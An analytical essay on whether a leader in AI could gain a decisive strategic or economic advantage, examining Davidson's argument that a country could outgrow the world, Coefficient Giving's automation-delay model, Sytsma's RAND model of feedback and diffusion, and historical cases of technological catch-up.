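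In a guest contribution to Grace's discussion of chapter 5, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Today's leading AI companies have much larger budgets, so they would need a smaller jump.

In Kokotajlo's argument, a leader that hoards its research wouldn't have to out-innovate the world, but rivals might respond by forming a coalition and sharing their research only with each other. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, since AI research depends on rare talented people who talk face to face. If a coalition did work, it would in effect be another project, and it might win.

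In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson says that very large single advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful secrets that one project keeps for a long time are each quite rare. One reader replied that a large advance and a broad one may well occur together, because an AI that could improve itself would produce both. If the three were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. That would rise to one time in a hundred if a large advance was always a broad one too.

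Hanson has also extrapolated from earlier changes in the world's growth rate to predict that the transition to an AI economy would last roughly a decade. That is twice the longest gap in Bostrom's table, so rivals' takeoffs would almost certainly overlap. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the trend but sees no justification for extending it to AI. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI.

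### What the leader gains by finishing first

If progress levels off after the takeoff, a follower six months behind reaches the same plateau six months later, however short the takeoff was. To stay ahead, the leader has to act during those six months or keep growing after them. Bostrom suggests that it could disable the competing projects and make its control permanent. He thinks the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage during its 49-month nuclear monopoly. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union got its own bomb. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the choice as using such an advantage before the rival catches up or giving it up, and argues that superintelligence would create the same incentive to act, though perhaps with less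 violent ways of doing so.

Six months may also be too short to turn new designs into power. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes a scenario in which China is six months ahead of the United States one night and has fusion, nanotechnology and starships the next morning. The essay questions such scenarios because computing power often limits AI progress. Even a superintelligent designer would need time to build the machines.

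If growth continues beyond strong superintelligence, the leader has less need to hurry, and its advantage could keep widening. A large lead might also become harder to close if the follower can no longer absorb the leader's advances. Bostrom compares such a follower to a cyclist who has dropped so far back that the riders ahead no longer provide shelter from the wind. The leader might also sabotage rival projects. However, Bostrom notes that an early self-improving AI could be especially easy to steal, because someone could carry the software on a portable drive. A rival that stole the finished system and had enough chips to run it could skip the takeoff.

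## Could one country come to produce most of the world's output?

In Bostrom's account, a project that finishes the takeoff first could secure its position by disabling its competitors. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in August 2025, considers whether the country that leads in AI might instead grow until it produced nearly everything, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the argument speculative, and he sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop it.

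### Why the larger economy could pull away

Today a country can use its output to add machines and buildings, but it can't add many more workers that way. AI and robots that could do all human work would remove that limit. The country could spend its output on artificial workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

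On a hyperbolic path, the largest economy grows fastest and its share of total output approaches 100%. Suppose one country produces 50% more than another and both grow at 3% a year. The smaller country is about 14 years behind. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years behind, but once output doubles every two years, a 14-year gap amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

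In this example, the two countries don't trade with or learn from each other. Davidson's objections to his own argument mostly concern what happens when they do.

### Trade and the need for more than half

Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the new AI at once, and the others traded among themselves but not with the United States, their bloc would be three times the size of the US economy and would start out growing three times as fast. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would therefore have to start with more than half of world output. The United States couldn't easily bargain for a bigger share, because without a deal its share would shrink towards zero.

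Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces 1 unit for every 3 produced by the rest of the world. An eightfold rise in that ratio would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of the total. The same calculation would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

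The analogy is loose, since more than two of those four centuries came before the Industrial Revolution. Even in 1900, Britain could also sell to a world market more than eleven times its own size, whereas an American economy producing 70% of world output would have to sell mostly at home. But the United States only needs to triple its output relative to everyone else's to reach half of the world total, so the argument would still work even if the British figure were far too high for the American case.

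A group of allies could start with just over half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%. Without Australia, the smallest of these economies, the group would produce just under half.

But no country makes everything it needs. An American chip industry cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. Its output would then recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell.

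Davidson therefore treats dependence on imports as a temporary setback. This assumes that the leader and the other countries would lose about the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 50%.

### Copying, precedent and space

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A government could guard its secrets more closely, but anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

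The leader's own companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. AI that can design a better factory is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside any one country. American companies, for example, would compete to rent their systems to German manufacturers. German factories would then produce the new robots, which would build the next generation there too. Each deal would make both sides richer and spread a little knowledge of the technology to the rest of the world. To stop this, the American government would have to ban deals that raised its own country's income.

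But copying would have to speed up along with growth. Otherwise the leader would pull away even while the followers kept copying, as in the Nelson–Phelps model.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He isn't sure that any country would make that effort, though a small group that had seized power might. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

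Allies might hesitate to leave other partners behind because of the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so everyone might prefer a rule against leaving any partner behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country wouldn't face the problem in the same way, because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

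Even a country that reached 90% of world output might not keep that share. Once technology neared its limits, growth would slow and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country claimed a share of the solar system in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its 90%.

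### How long a head start would be enough

Kokotajlo, commenting on the article, thought Davidson was too cautious. He argued that a six-month lead could let China, or perhaps even Israel, outgrow the rest of the world. He was assuming no war or embargo and a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast he co-wrote. He then qualified the Israeli example, saying that the United States would probably catch up fast if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power.

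A six-month lead gives the leader six months of rapid growth before anyone else starts. If output elsewhere stayed flat during that time, the leader's output would have to double at the following pace to exceed half of the world total.

| Leader's starting share of world output | Doublings needed | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (United States) | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| 20% (China) | 2 | 3 months |
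| 5% | 4.2 | 6 weeks |
| 0.5% (roughly Israel) | 7.6 | 24 days |

Davidson accepts that a leader able to build up more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months would win, but he doubts that factories and robots could multiply so fast. He guesses that soon after AI matched human abilities, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that pace, a six-month lead would raise the American share only from 25% to 32%.

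Whether a single company could outgrow the world depends on the same issue. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would have $512 trillion by the end of the nine months if its capital doubled every month, but only $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year.

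Davidson later decided that he had measured from too early a point, because the company would build most of its robots after its AI had improved far beyond human level, when better-designed robots might multiply much faster. He still thought a company probably wouldn't manage it, but he was less confident than before. Kokotajlo expected the rapid growth of software and of industry to overlap. He put the chance at between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying nanotechnology in under three months.

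Kokotajlo and Davidson also had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo pictured engineers working at human speed to reverse-engineer a product designed by a superintelligence. The product would be obsolete before they understood it. Davidson assumed that the engineers would have powerful AI of their own, either rented from the leader or bought from a rival six months behind. Once this difference became clear, Davidson agreed that a six-month lead could be too much to overcome. He estimated that at the speeds in *AI 2027*, the leader's advantage might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. But he expected other countries to get comparable AI once software progress levelled off, and they would have time to catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead.

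Existing companies might also hold out for a large share of the gains. Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and work with the second-place AI developer instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would get around this, for instance by buying the company or poaching its staff and suppliers. Davidson replied that recreating ASML's factories from its suppliers' output would still take months, which would use up most of the lead. He was more impressed by the suggestion that the leader might sabotage its rivals, because that would lengthen the lead.

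We can't judge much from the length of a country's lead without knowing how fast its physical economy could grow. There is no direct evidence about how quickly an economy of robots could copy itself, since nobody has built one.

### When automation reaches poorer countries late

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a model in August 2026 that deals with the gap between rich and poor countries. It divides the economy into tasks, each of which either people or machines carry out:

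Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, output depends more on machines, which a country can keep adding, and less on its limited supply of workers, so growth speeds up.

In the central scenario, f follows an S-curve. Automation starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again when only the hardest tasks remain. The leading economies take 15 years to complete automation, and their growth reaches 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. After 25 years, when they have also finished, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay.

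That factor of five doesn't depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If automation permanently raises annual growth from about 2% to about 18%, a ten-year delay multiplies the income ratio by e^1.6, or about 5. Shortening the takeoff from 15 years to five would open the gap sooner but wouldn't change its final size.

A faster takeoff might even make the gap smaller. If machine costs fell faster, the delay would be shorter, and a delay of 13 months, as in the earlier example, would multiply the income ratio by only 1.2 at 18% growth. The model fixes the final growth rate at 18% however quickly costs fall, so each year of delay widens the gap by the same factor. If faster progress also pushed growth well above 18%, the higher growth could cancel out the effect of the shorter delay.

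Coefficient Giving doubts the delay would shrink much. AI will probably automate work like banking, law and software first, and such work makes up more of a rich economy than of a poor one. Poor countries also pay higher interest when they borrow to buy robots, and many lack the reliable electricity and experienced managers to use them well. The ten-year figure is a judgement based on earlier technologies. It lies between the internet's six-year lag and the roughly 15 years smartphones took to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

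Current data fit the claim that poor countries start behind. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined employment figures for 141 countries with estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI, and found Europe and Central Asia 50% more exposed than sub-Saharan Africa. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than half of people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. But using a chatbot is very different from automating a factory, so we can't infer from these figures whether the delay will be ten years.

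Poorer countries could fall behind even without a delay. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models rich countries that already use more robots because their wages are higher, so every improvement in robots helps them more. Investors also move their money to the countries with more robots, and output in the poorer country falls for a time. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) is more open to a good outcome for poorer countries, in which AI makes technology easier to learn and adopt instead of mainly helping skilled workers and capable firms.

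None of this would give a single country most of the world's output. Coefficient Giving's poorer group has 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200, so it produces about a fifth of the world total. If its output fell by a factor of five relative to everyone else's, that share would drop to about 5%. Several countries, including the United States and China, would still produce the other 95%.

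What happens to the income gap next depends on growth after the takeoff. Coefficient Giving describes four possibilities.

| Continuation | Growth after the takeoff | Income gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Stays high everywhere | Stays about five times wider than with no delay | Stays at ten years |
| Fade | Slows in the leading economies first, then in the others | Closes again | Stays at ten years |
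| Singularity | Keeps accelerating | Grows without limit | Stays at ten years |
| Convergence | Stays high, and higher still in poorer countries | Closes | Shrinks |

As the boost fades, poorer countries still receive it ten years late, so they get the last of it after the leaders have slowed down. This closes the gap, but they don't recover the income they missed in the meantime. Coefficient Giving values the whole shortfall in its central scenario at $1.2 quadrillion in today's money, and each year cut from the delay at $42.6 trillion.

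Coefficient Giving hopes for convergence but doesn't expect it by default. Convergence requires growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, whereas the model's gains come from expensive machines that somebody owns. The singularity scenario is closest to Davidson's argument, and Coefficient Giving considers it too hard to predict. The leading countries might lock in their power permanently, or everything might become so abundant that differences in income stopped mattering.

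The model assumes that robots become good enough to do most physical work. If AI automated only office work, poorer countries could specialise in physical production for export. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point would then matter much less.

### Forecasts of smaller gains

Most economists expect AI to have a less dramatic effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in January 2026, examines whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the first, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The published estimates it lists of how much AI will raise output range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over about a decade.

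Even if the United States got all of such a gain, its share of world output would change as follows.

| Rise in American output relative to the rest of the world | American share |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 1.6% (the economist Daron Acemoglu's upper estimate) | 25.3% |
| 7% (Goldman Sachs) | 26% |
| 45% (the highest ten-year estimate) | 33% |
| Threefold | 50% |
| Eightfold (Davidson's comparison with Britain) | 73% |

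All the ten-year estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The Council cites Robin Hanson's calculation that AI able to do every human task would raise growth to 45% a year, but says that case is outside its paper's scope. At Hanson's rate, American output would triple in about three years. A six-month lead would raise the American share only to 29%.

Forecasters expect modest economic growth even when they expect AI to improve quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual American growth of only 2.5%. Economists gave extremely rapid AI progress a 14% chance. Even then, growth would reach just 3.5% by 2050, according to the researchers' summary in Marginal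 Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance, under the same rapid scenario, of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies in 2050, and at least 11% in emerging ones. Those figures don't suggest that rich countries would be growing faster than poor ones by then, although some respondents worried that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

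Coefficient Giving replies that these forecasters allow for regulation and other obstacles, while its 18% is for an economy that has overcome them. It adds that people who expected rapid AI progress have made more accurate predictions over the past five years. But those predictions were mostly about what AI can do, and the sceptics haven't yet been proved wrong about how quickly economies will put it to use.

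By the Council's own figures, the United States dominates the inputs to AI more than its use. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, although China's government also spends heavily on AI. The United States had about 74% of the AI computing power in a dataset that covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Yet Israel, which ranked last among the seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the United States. The United States also accounted for just 19% of ChatGPT's traffic.

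The administration wants to spread American AI further, and the Council describes technology exports as a way to establish global dominance. Davidson's reasoning implies that the United States would have to turn down many of those sales if it wanted to outgrow the rest of the world.

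## A model of when an AI lead feeds on itself

Davidson thought a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if its technology spread slowly. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses equations to model the opposing effects of growth and diffusion, to find out when a lead fades and when it keeps widening.

Sytsma calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage, in which feedback widens the leader's advantage in productivity and income until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it concerns only the economy, so a leader could have it without being able or willing to dominate anyone by force.

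### Three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which could be single countries or alliances. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can and stays under human control. Three gaps separate the blocs: the quality of their technology (Δx), how widely they deploy AI in their economies (Δz), and their hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supplies (Δh). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

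Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

dΔx/dt = Hx + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = Hz + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = Hh + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Here Δy is the income gap. The symbols λ and β have different meanings from those in the earlier equation for AI software research.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Hx, Hz, Hh | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
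| λx | How fast a technology gap closes by itself (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves the technology, by providing data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
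| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The "min" and "max" terms represent the hardware limit. If the leader wants a bigger deployment lead than its hardware lead allows, the hardware shortage slows deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and machines. If the leader has twice the follower's technology but no other advantage, its income is at first about 1.6 times the follower's. Better technology also makes it worthwhile to build more factories, which eventually raises the ratio to 2. Sytsma runs the model with two extreme assumptions about how fast capital adjusts. With fast capital, the adjustment is immediate, so the income gap is Δx + Δz. With slow capital, its speed depends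 on savings and the replacement of old equipment, and it takes roughly 8 to 14 years to get halfway.

### When the gaps close

In the simplest case, the head starts are over and hardware is plentiful. The first two equations then depend only on each other:

dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δz

dΔz/dt = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

Suppose both gaps grow at the same rate, r. Then (r − λx)Δx = βΔz and (r − λz)Δz = ρΔx. Multiplying these together and cancelling the gaps gives

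(r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ

or, expanded,

r² − (λx + λz)r + (λxλz − βρ) = 0

The two solutions for r add up to λx + λz and multiply to λxλz − βρ. The gaps close from any starting point only if both solutions are negative, which requires

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

In the second condition, λxλz measures how fast leads fade and βρ measures how strongly they reinforce each other. Better technology widens deployment, and wider deployment improves technology, so the loop breaks if either link is missing. Cunningham and colleagues also measure the feedback loops in AI research by multiplying the strengths of the links.

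In the two cases compared here, the leader starts 28% ahead and capital is fast. Technology and deployment leads fade equally fast in both cases, and each would halve in about three and a half years on its own.

| | Weak feedback | Stronger feedback |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.2 each | −0.2 each |
| β and ρ | 0.1 each | 0.3 each |
| λxλz compared with βρ | 0.04 > 0.01 | 0.04 < 0.09 |
| Income ratio at the start | 1.6 | 1.6 |
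| After 10 years | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| After 20 years | 1.07 | 40 |
| After 30 years | 1.03 | 23,000 |

With weak feedback, each gap loses 20% a year to diffusion and gains 10% from the other gap, so both shrink. If the feedback is strong enough that each gap gains 30% from the other, both widen, even though technology spreads to the follower just as fast. Because the gaps are logarithms, steady growth in them makes the income ratio rise faster and faster.

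A shortage of hardware can slow this process or reverse it. In one of Sytsma's examples, λx and λz are −0.2 and the feedback is very strong (β and ρ are 0.9). With plentiful hardware, the gaps would double every year. Once hardware runs short, the leader can increase its effective deployment only by earning more and buying more hardware, and the gaps double about every four and a half years. In another example, the gaps would widen if hardware were plentiful, but under the shortage they halve roughly every thirty years.

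With fast capital, a hardware shortage changes the second condition to λx(λh + μ) > βμ. If this condition fails, the leader's extra income buys hardware, which allows more deployment. Experience from deployment improves the technology, which raises income again. Sytsma calls this the hardware moat. It can keep widening the gap even if the technology spreads to the follower.

### What a faster takeoff changes

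If every rate in the model becomes ten times higher, both sides of the second condition become a hundred times larger. The gap therefore closes or widens just as it would have, but ten times sooner. In the example with stronger feedback, the leader would have 40 times the follower's income after two years instead of 20 years.

If diffusion doesn't keep up, a faster takeoff can turn a closing gap into a widening one. In the example with weak feedback, this happens once β and ρ more than double while λx and λz stay the same. Kokotajlo, replying to Forethought, expected diffusion to lag in this way.

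We can't work out from this model what happens to the time lead, because it tracks only the gaps between the blocs and not how fast either is growing. A hundredfold income gap would put the follower 6.6 years behind if its income doubled every year, but less than seven months behind if its income doubled every month. Gan's model tracks each country's capability separately, so it can give both the gap and the time lead.

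### The simulations

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma picked them at random from the ranges in the first table. Sytsma did 4,000 runs, 500 for each combination of fast or slow capital and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The head start is how long the leader gains ground for reasons outside the model, such as better research organisations, not how many months behind the follower is. This outside help then fades. At its highest setting, two years of it would give the leader about seven times the follower's technology, before any feedback.

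| Head start | Gap closes (fast capital) | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years (fast capital) | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The share of runs that converge stays at about a fifth however long the head start is, because the conditions for convergence don't depend on the size of the initial lead. A longer head start only means that diverging runs start with a bigger gap, so more of them reach a hundredfold gap in time. To reach a hundredfold gap from equality in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

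A hundredfold gap appears in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, or 96%, λx is positive, meaning that better technology widens the technology gap by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. Another 80 runs get there through the hardware moat, and only two through the loop between technology and deployment alone, because deployment usually hits a hardware limit first. Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology take only three years.

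The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the settings, also count as decisive economic advantages because their gaps never close. But after 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averages only about 30% more than the follower's. A gap of that size doesn't seem to meet the full definition, which requires that the follower can no longer do anything useful about it.

### How far a late response helps

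Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before responding. Under "full-stack denial", the follower tries to cut off the leader's supply of advanced chips and slow its construction of new infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each response prevents a hundredfold gap by year 20, counting only runs that would otherwise reach one.

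| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Where strong denial fails, it delays the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

The success rates in the middle column are low in large part because the assumed policies are weak. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. Since positive values of λx are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, a cut of that size would make about 12% of them negative, which is almost exactly the share of cases in which strong denial works. Weak and medium denial would make 4% and 8% negative, also close to the simulated results. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 might do far better, but Sytsma didn't test one.

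Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When technology is self-reinforcing, strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early enough, twice as many as when it starts at a fivefold gap. But force matters a great deal in runs without self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial that starts at a fivefold gap succeeds three times as often as weak denial. Acting early also matters partly because of the 20-year limit. In this model, a policy strong enough to reverse the feedback would eventually close a gap of any size, so starting it late fails only if the gap reaches a hundredfold first.

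### Why the run shares are not probabilities

Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible dynamics, not a forecast, but also cites the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap as evidence that decisive leads don't require exceptional assumptions. The parameter ranges don't support that conclusion. Sytsma draws λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in about 62% of draws. Because λz is always negative, λxλz is negative in those draws and can't exceed βρ. The gap is also bound to widen when hardware is short, so those draws assume divergence from the start.

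The other ranges also favour divergence. Having no evidence on how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, Sytsma lets β and ρ each vary from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while λxλz is at most 0.108, even with the fastest diffusion allowed. Most of the runs that converge do so because of hardware shortages, and only about 5% would converge if hardware were always plentiful.

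The upper bound of 0.50 for λx comes from a chain of assumptions:

- AI software currently doubles in efficiency every six months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year.
- Automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate.
- Half of software progress matters for the overall quality of a bloc's technology.
- A quarter of the leader's extra progress survives copying and other diffusion.

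Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. The last two factors are guesses. If a twentieth of the extra progress survived instead of a quarter, the bound would be about 0.1, and if half survived, it would be about 1. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power, which would leave well under half for software. Reducing software's share from 50% to 15% would lower the bound to about 0.16. But software's share could be higher in a takeoff, and the study doesn't show how much of a leader's extra progress would survive.

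Another problem is that the calculation estimates how much the leader would add to the gap each year, whereas λx is the gap's growth rate as a proportion of its current size. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a λx of 0.50, a leader that started 10% ahead would have technology more than a million times as good as the follower's after ten years, and after twenty years the ratio would have over 900 digits.

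The earlier equation for AI research gives a more direct estimate. When the leader is only slightly ahead, feedback contributes φ times the current growth rate to λx, where φ is the exponent that determines whether growth speeds up or slows down as AI improves. If software grows at 1.4 a year and φ is 0.39, the contribution is about 0.55. If φ is −0.54, its value after correcting for the chips that experiments need, the contribution is about −0.76. Diffusion lowers both figures. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that feedback is still below the self-sustaining threshold suggests that λx is negative for now, though they think the feedback is strengthening.

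Diffusion in Sytsma's model also becomes unrealistically weak as the gap grows. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower closes a fixed share of the absolute distance to the leader, so diffusion adds much more to its growth when it is far behind. If diffusion runs at 20% a year and the leader is 10% ahead, diffusion adds about 2 percentage points to the follower's yearly growth in both models. If the leader is a hundred times ahead, it adds about 92 points in Sytsma's model and nearly 2,000 in the Nelson–Phelps model.

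The report notes in a footnote that if catch-up strengthened with the gap, divergence would stop at a very large but finite gap, and fewer combinations of parameters would lead to divergence. But the final gap might not be very large. Suppose feedback widens the technology gap by 40% a year and diffusion narrows it by 20%, for a net λx of 0.2. In Sytsma's model, a 10% lead in technology would grow to about 180-fold in 20 years, even without deployment. With Nelson–Phelps diffusion, the lead would never exceed about 3.5-fold. The gap could still grow without limit if copying had a top speed, as in the logistic version of the catch-up model.

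The share of runs that end in a hundredfold gap depends mainly on how often λx is positive. About 78% of runs with a positive λx get there, compared with about 5% of the others. Keeping everything else the same but changing how often λx is positive gives these results:

| Share of runs with self-reinforcing technology | Share reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 62% (as simulated) | 51% |
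| All | 78% |

Someone who thinks self-reinforcing technology is unlikely should therefore expect far fewer hundredfold gaps than the simulations produced. Even the 5% figure depends on guesses about β and μ, and on the assumption that diffusion doesn't strengthen as the follower falls behind.

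## Leads in earlier periods of rapid technological change

Sytsma's results depend heavily on whether diffusion gets stronger as a follower falls behind. History gives some evidence on this, because in several earlier periods one country or company was clearly ahead, and we know roughly how long its rivals took to catch up.

### The Industrial Revolution

Growth in Britain, the first industrial economy, sped up slowly. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that income per head grew by 0.13% a year in England between 1086 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870. At the higher rate, income takes more than 140 years to double. Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy shrank less often and by less than other economies did.

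Britain's population was also growing, so its share of world output roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. The table gives the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of each share, in per cent.

| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Germany | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| United States | under 1 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Western Europe, including Britain | 22 | 23 | 33 | 33 |

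In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison warns that figures from before 1820 involve more conjecture.

Britain's head start over other industrialising countries was often short for individual inventions. Richard Arkwright began his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. A German merchant had a similar mill running near Düsseldorf by 1784, and Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in England, was spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The railway from Liverpool to Manchester opened in 1830. Germany's first steam railway followed five years later, with a locomotive from Newcastle and an English driver.

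To keep industrial technology from spreading abroad, the British Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Kokotajlo notes that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise anyway. He thinks an AI company could keep its secrets better than Britain did, because secrets can leak from far more places in a whole economy than in one company.

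The United States had higher income per head than Britain by the early twentieth century, but historians disagree about when it drew level. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* describes one series in which Britain was well ahead for most of the nineteenth century. Direct comparisons for particular years tend to show Britain behind. The Maddison Project adjusts its figures to fit two of those comparisons, which makes the countries level until about 1870. So it isn't clear that Britain had higher income per head than the United States during its most famous period of leadership.

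Broadberry thinks the United States and Germany overtook Britain more because workers left farms and services changed than because they gained on Britain in manufacturing, so copying British factories doesn't fully explain it. He also thinks weak competition made British firms slow to respond to new technology after 1870.

Countries that industrialised late fell much further behind in relative income. According to Coefficient Giving, British income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. But the lag in years has probably shrunk. By Broadberry's growth rates, Mali's income per head in 1800 was below England's in 1086, so Mali was more than 700 years behind. British income per head has grown roughly twelvefold since 1800, so Mali's today is about half of what Britain's was then. England was near that level at some point between 1400 and 1650, when its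 income per head barely changed, which puts Mali about 400 to 600 years behind today.

These are rough calculations from uncertain data, but the ratio of British to Malian income seems to have grown fivefold while Mali's lag in years shrank, because Britain grew much faster after 1800 than before.

### Catch-up after 1945

The post-war period offers evidence on what followers can do when the frontier moves steadily. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes world output growth from 1950 to 2003 as fairly steady despite enormous technical change.

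Japan's income per head was about a fifth of America's in 1950. By 2022, according to a chart in Forethought's article on outgrowing the world, Japan and South Korea had each reached about 90% of the American level. Other estimates are closer to two thirds. If American income per head grows at 2% a year, a country at 90% of the American level is about five years behind, and one at two thirds is about 20 years behind. In the same chart, China is at a little over a third of the American level, or about 50 years behind, and India is at less than a seventh, or about a century behind.

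Much of the technology reached followers through ordinary business. Sony, for example, made its first transistor radios under a licence from the American company Western Electric. Followers also bought machines, trained engineers and sold products to the leader's customers.

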